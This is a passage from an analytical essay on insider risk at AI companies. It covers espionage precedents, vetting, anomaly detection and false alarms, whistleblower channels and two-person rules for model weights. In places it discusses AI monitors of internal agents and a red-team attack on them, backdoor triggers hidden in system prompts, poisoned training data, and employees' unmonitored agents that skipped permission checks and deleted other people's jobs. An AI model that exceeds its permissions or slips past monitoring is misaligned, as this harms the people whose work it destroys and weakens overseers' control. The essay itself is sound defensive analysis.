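In the PERSEREC database, money was a leading motive during the Cold War, and loyalty to another country or cause became more important among spies who began after 1990. In the RAND study, guards committed 41% of the insider thefts, and about 10% of the crimes were conspiracies. These findings cover only people who were caught, and someone who spends the proceeds on a Jaguar, as Ames did, is more likely to be caught than someone who saves them.

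The databases also leave out innocent people who behave in the same way. In the Carnegie Mellon study, 97% of the saboteurs had already come to the attention of supervisors or colleagues for worrying behaviour. But if a company of 5,000 people has one saboteur, and 5% of its other staff also worry their managers in a given year, the company has about 250 innocent people to consider alongside the guilty one.

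While the CIA was looking for Ames, many other employees also showed warning signs. An investigator who had reviewed 90 employees in one office complained that "there are so many problem personalities...that no one stands out". Another employee had trouble with lie-detector tests and spent far more than his salary, but the extra money was his spouse's inheritance. The CIA removed him from sensitive work anyway, and the year-long inquiry into him diverted the only investigator assigned to the losses.

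Martin and Mercer (2025) acknowledge in *I'm Sorry Dave* that many established personnel security practices have little evidence behind them. *Seven Science-Based Commandments for Understanding and Countering Insider Threats*, which draws on 35 years of research at PERSEREC and elsewhere, gives a more hopeful view of what social science can contribute, but also describes significant gaps. Because the evidence is limited, an AI company should be wary of anyone who offers a reliable profile of a future traitor.

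### How well the comparison fits AI companies

Most employees of AI companies don't hold government security clearances, and their employers have fewer ways to investigate them. The CIA caught Ames by using a legal power to obtain his bank and credit card records. A private employer has no such power, and would normally have to persuade the police to open a case first.

AI developers have also grown quickly, so many people with sensitive access are fairly new. The engineer charged over the recorder at OpenAI had worked there for about 15 months. The Ames and Hanssen cases show that long service is little guarantee of loyalty, but colleagues did eventually report both men's unexplained money. They could do so because they had known the men for years. Developers know even less about some contractors. Martin and Mercer point out that the people who fine-tune AI systems are often poorly paid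 gig workers whose values the companies largely don't know.

AI companies also differ from intelligence agencies in culture. The agencies had a principle that people should see only what they needed for their work, even if they applied it badly. Researchers at AI companies often come from universities, where people are expected to share results and look into whatever interests them. At an AI company, an employee who habitually read other teams' files, as Hanssen did, might seem merely curious. This openness also helps safety, since colleagues can notice each other's mistakes.

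Theft of digital files is harder to notice. When Ames betrayed the CIA's sources, they began to disappear, and by the end of 1985 the agency knew that something was badly wrong. A company whose model weights have been copied still has the weights, and its products work as before. If the thief uses the copy quietly, there may be nothing like the missing agents to prompt an investigation.

Speed also matters more. Ames did his worst damage at a single meeting two months after he first approached the Soviets, and Hanssen passed some of his most damaging secrets within two months of volunteering to the KGB in 1985. If the CIA had caught Ames after one year instead of nine, it would still have lost most of the sources he exposed at that meeting. Someone who steals a model may need to succeed only once, so a control that blocks or delays the copying helps a developer much more than an excellent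 investigation afterwards.

An insider who misuses a model alone would also avoid much of what exposed the spies. Ames had to meet foreign officials, collect cash and explain his new house. A scientist who wants a model's help with a pathogen would not have to do any of this, so in this respect Ivins, if he was guilty, is the closer comparison.

AI companies have a great advantage because nearly everything their staff do with a model passes through a computer. After the FBI lost two of its best Soviet sources, it couldn't work out which of its employees had known about them. A joint CIA and FBI team took until August 1991 to list the 198 CIA employees who had had access to the cases lost in 1985 and 1986. A developer with complete logs could list everyone who had had access to a model, and what each person had asked it to do, in minutes.

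Logs may be incomplete, as Anthropic found with its contractors. They can also point to the wrong person, because an insider who uses a colleague's credentials, as the House committee says Snowden did, leaves that colleague's name in the record. Even an accurate log is no use if nobody reads it, as Hanssen's searches show. Bunn and Sagan advise managers to test their protections as realistically as they can, which is difficult and sometimes dangerous at a nuclear site. It can be fairly easy at an AI company, where a trusted employee can search internal systems for things they have no reason to see while the security team measures how long it takes for anyone to ask why.

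## Screening and monitoring employees

An insider-risk programme is a company's system for deciding whom to trust with what, and for noticing when that trust was misplaced. It begins before a person joins and continues after they leave. Much of the standard guidance comes from governments and from CERT, a security programme at Carnegie Mellon University. The university's *Understanding Insider Risk* (2022) gives the aim as reducing risks to critical assets "to acceptable levels", rather than eliminating them.

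### From hiring to departure

The first practice in Carnegie Mellon University's *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk* is to know which assets are critical and protect them. At an AI developer, these include model weights, training data, system prompts, helpful-only models and the systems that run the safeguards. A company that has listed these assets can screen people according to what they will be able to access, for example by checking a training engineer more thoroughly than a recruiter.

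Before hiring someone, the employer confirms the person's identity, education and past jobs. For sensitive work it may also check criminal records, debts and outside interests, as far as the law allows. These checks cover only the past, and Ames and Hanssen both began spying years after they joined. They are also weak against the insiders who worry Martin and Mercer most, those whom a foreign intelligence service or criminal group recruits and directs, because such a group can help its candidate look respectable.

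The leaders Gekker and colleagues interviewed wanted vetting designed for people with access to sensitive AI capabilities, and thought companies and governments should share responsibility for it. Such vetting was not among their top ten priorities.

Some employers repeat the checks after hiring. The US government used to reinvestigate people with top-secret clearances about every five years, and now runs ongoing automated checks of their criminal and financial records. A private company can't copy this, but it can ask staff to declare second jobs, investments and approaches from foreign officials, and review their suitability when they move to more sensitive work.

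Employees' access should match their jobs. In October 2024 Anthropic published non-binding plans to tie permissions to each role and to give employees only temporary access to model weights, which they would have to justify each time. In August 2026 it reported that it had cut the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems holding weights or customer data. Standing access is permission that stays in place between uses. People tend to accumulate it as they change teams, so a company has to remove permissions they no longer need.

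The company also logs who signed in, what they opened and what they copied, and keeps the logs somewhere that the people in them can't edit. Anomaly detection software searches these logs for unusual behaviour, usually by comparing each person with their own past or with colleagues in similar jobs. An engineer who suddenly downloads 50 times as many files as the rest of the team will stand out, but the software can't determine whether the engineer is stealing the files or has just taken over a project.

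When an employee's activity looks suspicious, investigators should first look for innocent explanations, and tell as few people as possible until they have done so. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, advises organisations to set up a team that includes legal and personnel staff as well as security specialists. This mix helps because a lawyer may know that the company asked an engineer to preserve files for a court case, and a manager may know about a new project that explains the activity.

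The last step comes when an employee leaves. According to Istari's *Common Sense Guide to Mitigating Insider Threats*, a consultancy's summary of CERT's guide, dismissal and resignation are the two stressors that most often lead to an insider incident. The guide draws on 3,000 cases. Employers should therefore end a leaver's access promptly and review what the person copied in the preceding weeks. In 2023, the British government's personnel security authority changed its definition of an insider to include anyone who used to have access, which makes sense because a former researcher can remember a lot.

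The same cases show that insiders most often take data out by email, on removable media and on paper. This pattern comes from ordinary companies and documents, so it is a reasonable guide to how an AI developer might lose research secrets but a poor guide to the theft of model weights, which are far too large to email or print.

### Fraudulent hires and borrowed vetting

Some insiders are not who they claim to be. North Korea has placed thousands of IT workers in remote jobs at foreign companies under false or stolen identities, mainly to earn money for the government. Helpers in the United States receive the company's laptop so that the worker seems to be in the country. In July 2025 an American court sentenced one helper to eight and a half years in prison for a scheme that placed workers at 309 US companies.

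KnowBe4, a security training company, hired one of these workers in 2024 as a software engineer for its internal AI team. The applicant had passed four video interviews and a background check, which came back clean because the applicant was using another person's real identity. KnowBe4's monitoring software detected malware on the worker's new laptop almost as soon as it arrived, and the company said it lost no data. Monitoring made up for the failed vetting in this case, partly because the worker did something conspicuous so early.

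Most of these workers seem to want a salary, and some do the job well enough to keep it for months. But the FBI warned in January 2025 that some had stolen source code and threatened to release it unless they were paid. In June 2025 the Justice Department alleged that people in one scheme had obtained export-controlled data from a Californian defence contractor that makes AI-powered equipment. A government that wanted an AI model would have even more reason to place workers at an AI developer.

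AI has made the fraud easier. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that North Korean operatives were using Claude to pass technical interviews and then to do the work, although some could not have programmed or written professional English without it. AI is also making video interviews less reliable. The obvious remedy is to meet new employees in person, check their documents and hand them the laptop, and to give them little access until then. This makes remote hiring slower and more expensive, but it is only needed for jobs that give access to something worth protecting.

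Developers often leave the vetting of contractors to the vendors that supply them. A vendor that is paid to fill positions quickly has little reason to reject people, and the developer may not know the contractors' names. Anthropic found that many of its human feedback vendors could not have screened out someone who wanted to make a weapon. A developer can write its own standards into the contract and inspect how the vendor applies them. If it can't verify the vetting, it should give contractors the same access as a stranger, usually a model with the public safeguards on.

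### Tests on invented employees

Anomaly detectors are hard to test because companies rarely publish logs of their employees' activity and almost never know whether those logs include a malicious insider's activity. CERT therefore created synthetic logs of logins, emails, web visits, file copies and removable drive use at a fictional company. Researchers around the world have used this data to compare their methods.

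One popular version covers 1,000 invented employees over about 17 months. Seventy of them are malicious and follow a few set scenarios. In one, an employee who had never worked late starts logging in at night, copies files to a removable drive and soon leaves the company. In another, a disgruntled system administrator steals a supervisor's password and sends an alarming message to all the staff.

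A detector that finds these 70 people can recognise the scenarios CERT wrote, and one that misses them is unlikely to do better elsewhere. Finding them is much weaker evidence that a detector would work at a real company, where fewer than 7% of staff are malicious and innocent staff behave in more unusual ways. Real employees have sick children, change teams, work through the night before a launch and forget to return files, and a simulated workforce includes such oddities only if its designers thought to add them.

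A later version is closer to reality, with five malicious people among 4,000. But with so few, accuracy is an almost meaningless measure of success, because a detector that never flagged anybody would be right about 3,995 people, or 99.9%. The useful figures are how many of the five a detector finds and how many innocent people it flags.

In 2013, a team led by the American contractor SAIC tried a harder test, using the real computer activity of about 5,500 people at a large company, into which a separate red team had inserted invented misconduct. An AI developer could do the same with its own logs, but it would have to repeat the test often because its employees' habits change quickly. For example, thousands of commands from one account at three in the morning would have looked like an intruder a few years ago, but now they probably come from an AI agent that an employee left running overnight.

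### When nearly every alarm is false

Even an excellent detector would produce mostly false alarms, because malicious insiders are so rare. Suppose, for illustration, that 2,000 people have access to a company's systems and that one person in 10,000 turns malicious each year. The company would then expect one malicious insider every five years. If its detector catches 90% of malicious insiders and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else each year, it would produce about 100 false alarms in those five years.

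The detector would find 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 real insiders a year. It would also flag 1% of roughly 2,000 innocent people, or about 20 a year, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real. On average, the company would wait five and a half years for a true detection and investigate about 110 innocent employees in that time.

The table changes one assumption at a time. All the figures are invented.

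| Assumption | True detections a year | False alarms a year | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 0.18 | 20 | 0.9% |
| The detector catches every insider | 0.20 | 20 | 1.0% |
| One person in 1,000 turns malicious | 1.8 | 20 | 8% |
| The detector wrongly flags 0.1% | 0.18 | 2 | 8% |
| The company watches only its 100 most sensitive staff | 0.009 | 1 | 0.9% |

The share of alarms that are real depends mainly on how many innocent people the detector flags, and catching more insiders hardly improves it. The example's false-alarm rate of 1% a year is also optimistic. If the detector wrongly flagged 1% of people every working day, the company would have some 5,000 false alarms a year, and its investigators would soon stop reading them.

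Nobody knows the rate at which employees of AI companies turn malicious. It could be well above one in 10,000 if foreign states are recruiting them, and the damage from a single case could be enormous. Twenty false alarms a year may then be acceptable, depending on what happens to the 20 people. If an investigator spends an afternoon checking the logs and finds that an engineer had started a new project, little harm is done. But if the company suspends everyone who is flagged, it will punish about 110 innocent people for every guilty one.

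A second check helps if its mistakes are independent of the first check's. A second, independent detector with the same error rates would reduce the 20 false alarms to 0.2 and keep 0.16 of the 0.18 true ones, so nearly half of the remaining alarms would be real. In practice, the two detectors would often be wrong about the same people, because both are likely to flag someone who works odd hours on an unusual project.

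Decoys avoid much of this problem. Anthropic's 2024 plans included fake model weights that sound an alarm when somebody touches them. No one's job involves opening a fake, so innocent people should very rarely set it off. If a decoy caught 30% of the insiders in the example and flagged one innocent person in 10,000, almost a quarter of its alarms would be real. Its alarms would be far more useful to investigators than the detector's, but it would miss most of the insiders.

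Because deliberate tampering is rare, it is also hard to keep checking for it. Anthropic used to check a sample of its post-training data against Claude's constitution. In October 2026 it wrote that this process had found nothing its other reviews weren't already catching, and that it no longer ran the process routinely. That may be a sensible use of people's time, but a check for deliberate tampering would nearly always find nothing in an honest company, so a run of empty results is a weak reason to stop it.

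### "Eyes on everything"

One goal in Anthropic's public Frontier Safety Roadmap is to move towards an "eyes on everything" state, in which the company keeps central records of all its critical AI development and uses AI to analyse them. The AI would look for security threats and for "concerning behavior by insiders (both human and AI)". The risks that concern Anthropic include theft, sabotage and secret manipulation of a model's training.

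The target date is 1 January 2027, which was already in the May 2026 version of Anthropic's roadmap. The goal was still open in the 19 October update. Anthropic marked another goal with the same deadline, on automated red-teaming, as finished early in that update, but gave no progress report on this one. The date matters because Anthropic thinks its models could automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, and it expects to have most of its goals in place by then.

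A language model could improve on ordinary anomaly detection software, which mostly counts things such as files and logins. The model could read a flagged engineer's messages and find the one in which a manager handed them the project, which would clear the engineer before any person became involved. It could also connect small events in different systems that no human would have time to compare. It is unclear whether this would lower the false alarm rate enough, and a model that reads everyone's messages will also find many more things that look suspicious.

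Anthropic already uses AI to monitor its staff's use of agents, although the monitors look for misbehaving models rather than disloyal employees. The share of traffic they read ranges from everything in one category to one exchange in 5,000 in another, according to ai.rud.is. A second stage removes likely false alarms and passes about 50 agent runs a week to human reviewers. In early 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking the system and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* concludes that outsiders can't judge how well such monitoring works from what Anthropic and OpenAI have published.

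Anthropic's records were far from complete when an employee's unmonitored agents deleted jobs, the programs that people had running on a sensitive computing cluster. The company was not logging the employee's use of AI and learned of the agents only from the deletions.

Anthropic believes the agent responsible meant to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake, but it can't confirm this because there is no record to check. Nothing suggests that the employee intended any harm. But a malicious employee who used the same gap to read or copy something, without touching other people's jobs, might have gone unnoticed.

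The company has since added controls that it thinks would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the usual permission checks, and its monitoring now covers most, but not all, internal use of agents. The first test of "eyes on everything" should therefore be whether the records include every person and every agent with access to a sensitive system, because even a more capable reviewer can't find activity that was never logged.

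A central record of everything a company's researchers do also contains its research secrets, and anyone who can search it can see information that compartmentalisation is supposed to keep from them. The company would have to guard the record as closely as the model weights and log every search.

### What monitoring costs

Carnegie Mellon University's guide covers privacy, civil liberties and the EU's data protection rules near the beginning. The warning signs investigators most want to know about, such as debt, divorce, drinking and depression, are also the most private. In 2020 a German regulator fined the clothing company H&M €35.3 million because managers at a service centre in Nuremberg had kept notes on employees' illnesses, family problems and religious beliefs. Those managers were not looking for spies, but an overzealous insider-risk team could easily collect the same kind of information.

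A company can avoid much of this intrusion by monitoring its assets more closely than its employees. A log of who opened the model weights, for example, contains very little about anyone's private life. Investigators could then consult records of an employee's private life only when they have a specific reason and someone outside the team has agreed.

Monitoring may also weaken the loyalty it is meant to protect. In experiments that Thiel and colleagues published in 2022, American workers who were told they were under electronic surveillance cheated more on a set of tasks than workers who were not. The researchers attributed this to people feeling less responsible for their own behaviour when they are watched. The effect shrank when employees thought their employer treated them fairly. Cheating on a small task is very different from stealing a model, so the result is better evidence about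 everyday rule-breaking than about espionage. Everyday rule-breaking still matters, because careless insiders cause much of the harm.

Openness about the monitoring probably helps. Anthropic gives all its full-time employees the unredacted version of its roadmap, which describes protections that it hides from the public. However, this means a malicious full-time employee can read about those protections too.

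Suspicion falls unevenly on employees because governments worry most about Chinese espionage. According to a count by the think tank MacroPolo, roughly as many of the leading AI researchers at American institutions took their first degree in China as in the United States. From 2018 to 2022 the US Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a programme against economic espionage. Several of its cases against academics of Chinese origin collapsed, including one against Gang Chen, an engineering professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The department dropped the programme's name and approach after critics said it encouraged bias.

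Nationality is almost useless as a way to pick suspects. If one group in the earlier example were twice as likely as everyone else to turn malicious, 9,998 of every 10,000 people in it would still be innocent. There is still an argument for paying attention to nationality, because some governments put pressure on citizens abroad by threatening their relatives, and an employer that ignores this can't protect the people affected. A company does better to apply the same checks to everybody with the same access, and to offer confidential help to anyone who comes under pressure.

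### Whistleblowers

An employee gathering evidence of wrongdoing can look much like a thief in monitoring data, because both read files outside their own project, make copies and contact people outside the company. Managers with better monitoring will also learn sooner that someone is preparing a complaint, and an employee who expects this may decide to say nothing.

A dispute at OpenAI shows how hard it can be to tell whether an employee was dismissed for leaking or for raising concerns. In April 2024 the company dismissed a researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, for allegedly leaking information. Aschenbrenner says that the document was harmless, and that the company also cited a memo he had sent to the board about poor security. OpenAI denies that the concerns he raised led to his dismissal. Outsiders can't tell who is right. Most of his colleagues couldn't either, and they had to decide whether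 it was safe to raise concerns themselves.

The usual response is to give employees a protected way to report problems. Anthropic describes three channels for its staff: an emergency system for harmful uses of its services, a general forum for safety suggestions, and an anonymous channel for possible violations of its Responsible Scaling Policy. In March 2026 it published an update to its anti-retaliation policy that added reporting channels and a way to ask informally whether something might be a violation. The informal option is useful because people who notice a problem are often unsure whether it is a violation.

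Channels for employee complaints also help to catch insiders. Employees who trust the company to handle a complaint about management are more likely to report a worry about a colleague. In 1989, a colleague's report pointed the CIA to the right person years before any technical system did.

An anonymous reporting form offers little protection if the company logs every page its laptops open. The reporting channel should run outside the company's systems, and the people who receive reports should not answer to the managers whom the reports concern. The insider-risk team needs a rule against searching the logs to find out who made a report, and someone independent has to check the record of searches to make sure the team follows the rule.

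Protected channels do not settle what should happen when an employee goes to a regulator or a journalist instead. If someone takes model weights outside the company, it has good reason to investigate whatever the motive, because the weights can't be recovered. It has much less reason to look for the source of a document showing that a safeguard was switched off. Managers embarrassed by such a document are badly placed to judge the difference between the two cases. The executives who control the monitoring are insiders too, and central records protect the company from them only if someone they can't dismiss can read those records.

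## Two-person rules

A two-person rule blocks a sensitive action until a second authorised person takes part, whereas monitoring mostly detects what an employee has already done. The rule is especially useful for actions that can't be undone, such as copying model weights. The best-developed version protects American nuclear weapons.

### Guarding nuclear weapons

*Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's handbook on nuclear weapons, calls the two-person rule the most important aspect of procedural security. At least two people must be present whenever anyone has authorised access to a weapon. Both must have passed a screening programme that covers their background, health and work record, and must know the task well enough to recognise a wrong or unauthorised action.

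The second person must know enough about the work to recognise an unauthorised act. A guard who knows nothing about warheads could watch a technician sabotage one without realising it. The second person also has a duty to act. The U.S. Air Force's *DAFI 91-101* (2020), an instruction on nuclear safety and security, requires team members to stop an unauthorised act immediately and report it. They must also report anyone who has had the opportunity to tamper with a weapon alone, even if that person did nothing.

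The Air Force restricts who can pair up. Two people with only interim certification can't form a team, and the guard at an entrance doesn't count as the second person for someone inside. Anyone with access to Sigma 14 information, which concerns ways of defeating a weapon's controls, can't be on a team that could reach a weapon.

Locks and keys make the rule harder to ignore. In American missile silos, the launch crew has to turn two keys placed too far apart for one person to reach both, according to The President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule*. During some maintenance work, the Air Force lets one person watch a door that has two combination locks, as long as nobody knows both combinations. If the watcher knows one of them, the maintenance team also puts a numbered seal on the door and checks the number with somebody off site. No spare seals may stay at the site, presumably so that nobody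 can break a seal and replace it unnoticed.

Even if a missile crew agrees to launch, it needs a code from outside, which it receives only after the president has authorised the launch. But the president doesn't need anyone's agreement. Military leaders give advice and help confirm that the order is genuine, but neither they nor Congress can overrule it, according to the Congressional Research Service. Officers are required to obey only legal orders, but the research service thinks doubts about an order's legality would more likely lead to consultation and a changed order than to a refusal.

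The two-person rule for nuclear weapons governs how people carry out a launch order, and does very little to stop a bad order from the president. The president can give that order alone because there may be little time to decide. Missiles from Russia could arrive in about 30 minutes, and some analysts estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to make a decision. Some members of Congress and outside analysts argue that the president would have time to consult Congress in less extreme cases, such as a decision to use nuclear weapons first. An AI company has much less reason to give one person this kind of authority, since hardly any decision about a model has to be made in ten minutes.

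### The NSA after Snowden

In July 2013, weeks after Edward Snowden's leaks, Deputy Defence Secretary Ashton Carter announced a "two-man rule" for the NSA's system administrators. Fox News reported that they would have to work with a colleague when they used their elevated access to read sensitive intelligence. According to LXer, the NSA's director, Keith Alexander, said the agency had about 15,000 sites to fix, which would take time.

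Three years later, the Department of Defense Inspector General examined seven of the 40 security measures that the NSA had begun after the leaks. One required two people to be present in data centres and machine rooms, and the NSA had only partly put it into practice. Auditors found unlocked server racks and other sensitive equipment at three of the four sites they visited. Locks matter even when two people are present, because they may not be watching each other in a large machine room.

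The agency had also failed to reduce the number of people with privileged access. Before the leaks it did not know how many there were. Afterwards it revoked some users' access and made them reapply, but the total then kept rising. The NSA had told Congress in June 2015 that 34 of the 40 measures were complete, but the auditors found that some of these had been only partly done. The agency defended its progress as "a good news story" and said that no single measure could eliminate the threat. Government Executive (2017) quotes the auditors' conclusion that the work "did not fully meet the intent" of reducing the risk from insiders.

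In 2018, the NSA's inspector general listed two-person controls among the plans the agency had not implemented, according to The Daily Beast. Defense One (2019) reported the same shortcoming, and Burgess, a former CIA officer, found it again in a later report.

These audits are good evidence that the rule is hard to introduce across a large organisation, even one with a strong reason to hurry. But they looked at doors and equipment rather than at what happened when an administrator asked a colleague to help with something improper, so they are poor evidence of how well the rule works once in place. It does not seem to be publicly known whether the rule has ever stopped anyone.

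An insider can also get around a two-person rule with borrowed credentials, like those Snowden reportedly obtained from colleagues. A computer system that requires only two logins would accept both from the same person, so it needs a way to confirm that two people are involved, such as a physical security key for each.

### From a code change to a weight export

Most software companies already have a version of the two-person rule. For example, if an engineer submits a change to the program that decides which requests go to a blocking classifier, a colleague sees exactly which lines are different and approves or rejects them. A separate build system then turns the approved code into a working program and signs it with a cryptographic key that neither person holds. The company's servers check the signature and do not run anything without one.

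Each step protects the one before it. The colleague's approval has to apply to one exact version, or the engineer could change the code after the review. The build system has to use that version, not a copy on the engineer's laptop. If the servers will run unsigned programs, a malicious engineer can skip the review.

The same steps apply to the other ways an insider could change or copy a model:

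| Action | What the second person examines | What the system enforces |
|---|---|---|
| Changing a system prompt | The old and new wording, and the model's answers in a test | The prompt in use matches the approved text |
| Starting a training run | The sources of the data, the code, the settings and the starting checkpoint | The run uses only the approved versions, and the system signs the result |
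| Granting a safeguard exemption | Who gets it, for which model, why and for how long | Only the named people are exempt, logging stays on, and the exemption expires |
| Exporting weights | Why anyone needs a copy, and where it is going | The transfer goes only to the approved destination |

A system prompt is the easiest to review because anyone can read it. A second reviewer would very probably have caught the instruction to ignore sources that criticised Elon Musk. Subtler edits are harder to catch. Banerjee and Aarne point out that a malicious system prompt could contain the trigger for a backdoor already trained into the model. The trigger might be an ordinary phrase, and a reviewer unaware of the backdoor would have no reason to object to it.

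A training run is much harder to review, since nobody can read trillions of words of data to find a few hundred poisoned documents. A reviewer can confirm that the data came from approved sources and that the settings are normal, but this falls well short of the nuclear standard, under which both people can recognise a wrong act. Two signatures on a training run are therefore only weak evidence that the data is clean.

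For exemptions, an expiry date may be more valuable than a second person's approval. Whoever at Anthropic created the flag that turned off classifiers for internal traffic presumably had a sensible reason, and a second person might well have agreed. But if the exemption had expired after a month, someone would have had to ask, long before the eleventh month, who was using it.

The two-person rule is best suited to exports of model weights, because these should be rare and the reviewer doesn't need to understand the model to ask why a copy has to be exported.

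Banerjee and Aarne recommend that several people authorise the release of a new model, and that someone independent check that the model in use is the one they authorised. A log should record who approved the release, what tests they relied on and how they intended the model to behave. They would apply similar controls to the filters that remove poisoned training data. Otherwise, an insider could let poisoned data through by swapping in a worse filter, without touching the data.

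### The controls that developers describe

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic says that a second employee must approve requests for access to model weights and other sensitive resources. It withheld some details for public safety. Several other controls make the approval harder to get around. Only approved, company-managed devices can sign in to systems that contain weights. Staff with privileged cloud accounts must prove their identity again every hour, and technical restrictions keep weights out of storage that the company doesn't control.

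A footnote in the same report defines the "sophisticated insiders" whom Anthropic left out of scope as people who have lasting access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. This definition depends on access rather than skill, and it seems to include everyone whose requests the second employee is supposed to review. Anthropic therefore had a two-person control but did not claim that it would stop the people it applies to. The company has since reduced the number of accounts with lasting access, which should send more people through the approval process.

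Anthropic's code goes through a different process, in which Claude reviews changes before they enter the company's shared code. Another Claude-based monitor looks for differences between what a change is supposed to do and what it actually does. Where appropriate, automatic tests check that new infrastructure code doesn't break security rules, for example by letting two computers communicate when they shouldn't. In February, however, Claude's review could not block changes, and research code was less likely than infrastructure code to pass through the monitor.

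The extra checks that xAI promised in May 2025 were narrower and concerned only changes to Grok's prompt.

### The chance of two malicious insiders

A simple calculation shows roughly how much a second person helps. Suppose 100 people at a company have access to a model's weights, and each has a one in 10,000 chance of turning malicious in a given year. The company should then expect 100 × 0.0001 = 0.01 malicious insiders a year, or one a century. If each person could copy the weights alone, the company should also expect one theft a century.

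If a colleague has to approve every copy, but inattentive reviewers pass 10% of bad requests, the expected number of successful thefts falls to 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 a year, or one every thousand years.

A malicious insider could also get approval from another malicious insider. There are 100 × 99 ÷ 2 = 4,950 possible pairs among 100 people. The chance that both people in a particular pair turn malicious in the same year is 0.0001 × 0.0001, or one in 100 million. Multiplying the two gives about 0.00005 malicious pairs a year, or one in 20,000 years. This is an overestimate of the risk, because it assumes that the two would find each other. On these numbers, careless reviewers pose about 20 times as much risk as malicious ones.

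That comparison assumes independence, meaning that one person turning malicious makes it no more likely that a colleague will. There is good reason to doubt this, because a malicious insider can recruit a colleague. If one in ten succeeds, the company should expect 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 malicious pairs a year, which is 20 times the original figure and equal to the number of thefts that careless reviewers miss.

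A shared grievance can have an even larger effect. If nobody turns malicious in a normal year, but once a century a bitter dispute gives each of the 100 people a one in 100 chance of doing so, each person's average risk is still one in 10,000 a year. But in the year of the dispute, the company should expect 4,950 × 0.01 × 0.01, or about 0.5 malicious pairs. Averaged over the century, that is about 0.005 pairs a year, 100 times as many as if people turned malicious independently.

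| Assumption (all figures invented) | Expected number a year | About one every |
|---|---|---|
| No second person | 0.01 thefts | 100 years |
| Reviewers pass 10% of bad requests | 0.001 thefts | 1,000 years |
| The same, but the insider can try five reviewers | 0.004 thefts | 240 years |
| Malicious pairs, if people turn independently | 0.00005 pairs | 20,000 years |
| Malicious pairs, if one insider in ten recruits a colleague | 0.001 pairs | 1,000 years |
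| Malicious pairs, with a shared grievance once a century | 0.005 pairs | 200 years |

Real crimes suggest that independence is a bad assumption. In the example, independent pairs are 0.5% as common as malicious individuals, but about 10% of the crimes in RAND's 1990 database of guarded sites were conspiracies. The 10% figure doesn't apply directly to AI companies, but it suggests that people who commit crimes together rarely find each other by chance. Coercion can also produce two insiders at once, as in the Northern Bank robbery.

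The company can reduce these risks by choosing the reviewer at random from another team, since that person is less likely to share the grievance or be the insider's friend. Choosing two reviewers who report to the same manager would be a mistake, because the manager could pressure both.

### Reviewers who approve everything

The 10% pass rate in the example may be too optimistic. If those 100 people each make one request a week, their reviewers see about 5,000 requests a year. If one malicious insider appears each century and makes a single bad request, only one request in half a million is bad. Most reviewers would never see a bad request, which makes it difficult to stay alert for one.

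Anthropic's coding agent usually has to ask the user before running a command that the user hasn't already allowed. The company found that its own staff's reviews of these commands were weak even against simple attempts to make a harmful command look relevant. It thinks this is probably because nearly all the commands are harmless, so people stop being careful. Most users had also set the agent to make code changes without asking. These people were reviewing a machine's work, and most people would probably find it more awkward to question a colleague.

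The average pass rate can also be misleading. Suppose one reviewer in ten approves everything and the other nine catch every bad request. The average pass rate for bad requests is 10%, but an insider who knows which reviewer approves everything and can choose that reviewer will succeed every time. Random assignment lowers the insider's chances to 10% per request. This helps only if rejections have consequences, because an insider who can quietly try five random reviewers has a 41% chance of getting through. The system should therefore record every rejected request and send suspicious ones to the security team.

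A company can measure how attentive its reviewers are by planting bad requests. Banerjee and Aarne recommend a similar test for data filters, using samples known to be malicious. Airports test baggage screeners by adding images of fake weapons to the X-rays. If a security team plants 50 bad requests in a year and reviewers catch all of them, the reviewers probably miss fewer than 6% of such requests. The tests also give reviewers a reason to keep looking, because they can expect to see bad requests at their own company.

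AI reviewers may be a useful addition because they don't get bored and can read every request at any hour. Anthropic tested a Claude-based supervisor on 187 invented cases of an agent attempting subtle attacks, and it caught 91%, which is roughly as good as the human reviewers in the example. It did better on some smaller sets. However, the attacks came from models rather than from employees who knew the supervisor and wanted to get past it. A human and an AI may also miss the same things, such as a request with a plausible but false explanation. It would be sensible to let the AI block a request until a person has looked at it, but not to let it replace the person.

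### Emergencies

Nearly every two-person rule has an exception for emergencies. If a product fails at three in the morning and the only engineer awake knows how to fix it, most companies will want the engineer to act alone. An insider can exploit this exception by waiting for an emergency or causing one.

The Air Force allows people to break the two-person rule when there is an immediate threat to someone's safety or a weapon's security. It doesn't accept exercises as emergencies, and it requires a report afterwards. An AI company could let one engineer use an emergency override that immediately alerts the security team and expires after an hour, with a review the next morning.

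The actions the override allows matter more than how long it lasts. An engineer dealing with a failure may need to restore the previous system prompt, restart a server or withdraw a model. Each of these returns the system to a state that two people have already approved, or makes it do less. It is hard to think of a failure that one person could fix only by copying the weights to a new place or turning off a classifier, so the override should not allow either. A restarted server can be reviewed the next morning, but a review then would be too late to prevent the theft of a model.

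### Administrators who control the rule

The administrators who maintain the system that enforces the rule may be able to add a name to the list of reviewers, create a second account for themselves, or switch the check off for a few minutes. The Air Force deals with a similar problem by keeping people with Sigma 14 access, who know the most about defeating the controls, away from the weapons.

A company can start by requiring a second person to approve any change to the list of reviewers or the approval software. It can also separate the jobs so that nobody with access to the weights can change the approval system.

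Cryptography offers a stronger version of the two combination locks. The company encrypts the weights and splits the key among several people, so that any two of them can unlock a copy together but none can alone. An administrator who tampers with the approval software gains little, because the software doesn't hold the key. But a model has to be unlocked to run, so thousands of servers may hold usable weights at any time, and the company needs separate controls on the people who run them.

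The last defence against an approval system's administrators is a log they can't edit. If the system copies each decision to that log, administrators may still be able to switch off the check, but they can't easily hide that they did.

### Executives who can overrule it

Banerjee and Aarne observe that senior leaders may also influence the internal review process, so an executive could get a request approved without tampering with anything. A reviewer may approve a request from the chief executive without asking why, and the company could dismiss a reviewer who refuses and appoint someone more cooperative. Banerjee and Aarne cite Theranos, Enron and Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests as examples of what can happen when powerful people are not accountable. All three frauds needed the help, or at least the silence, of many employees, so the number of people involved was not enough to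 prevent them.

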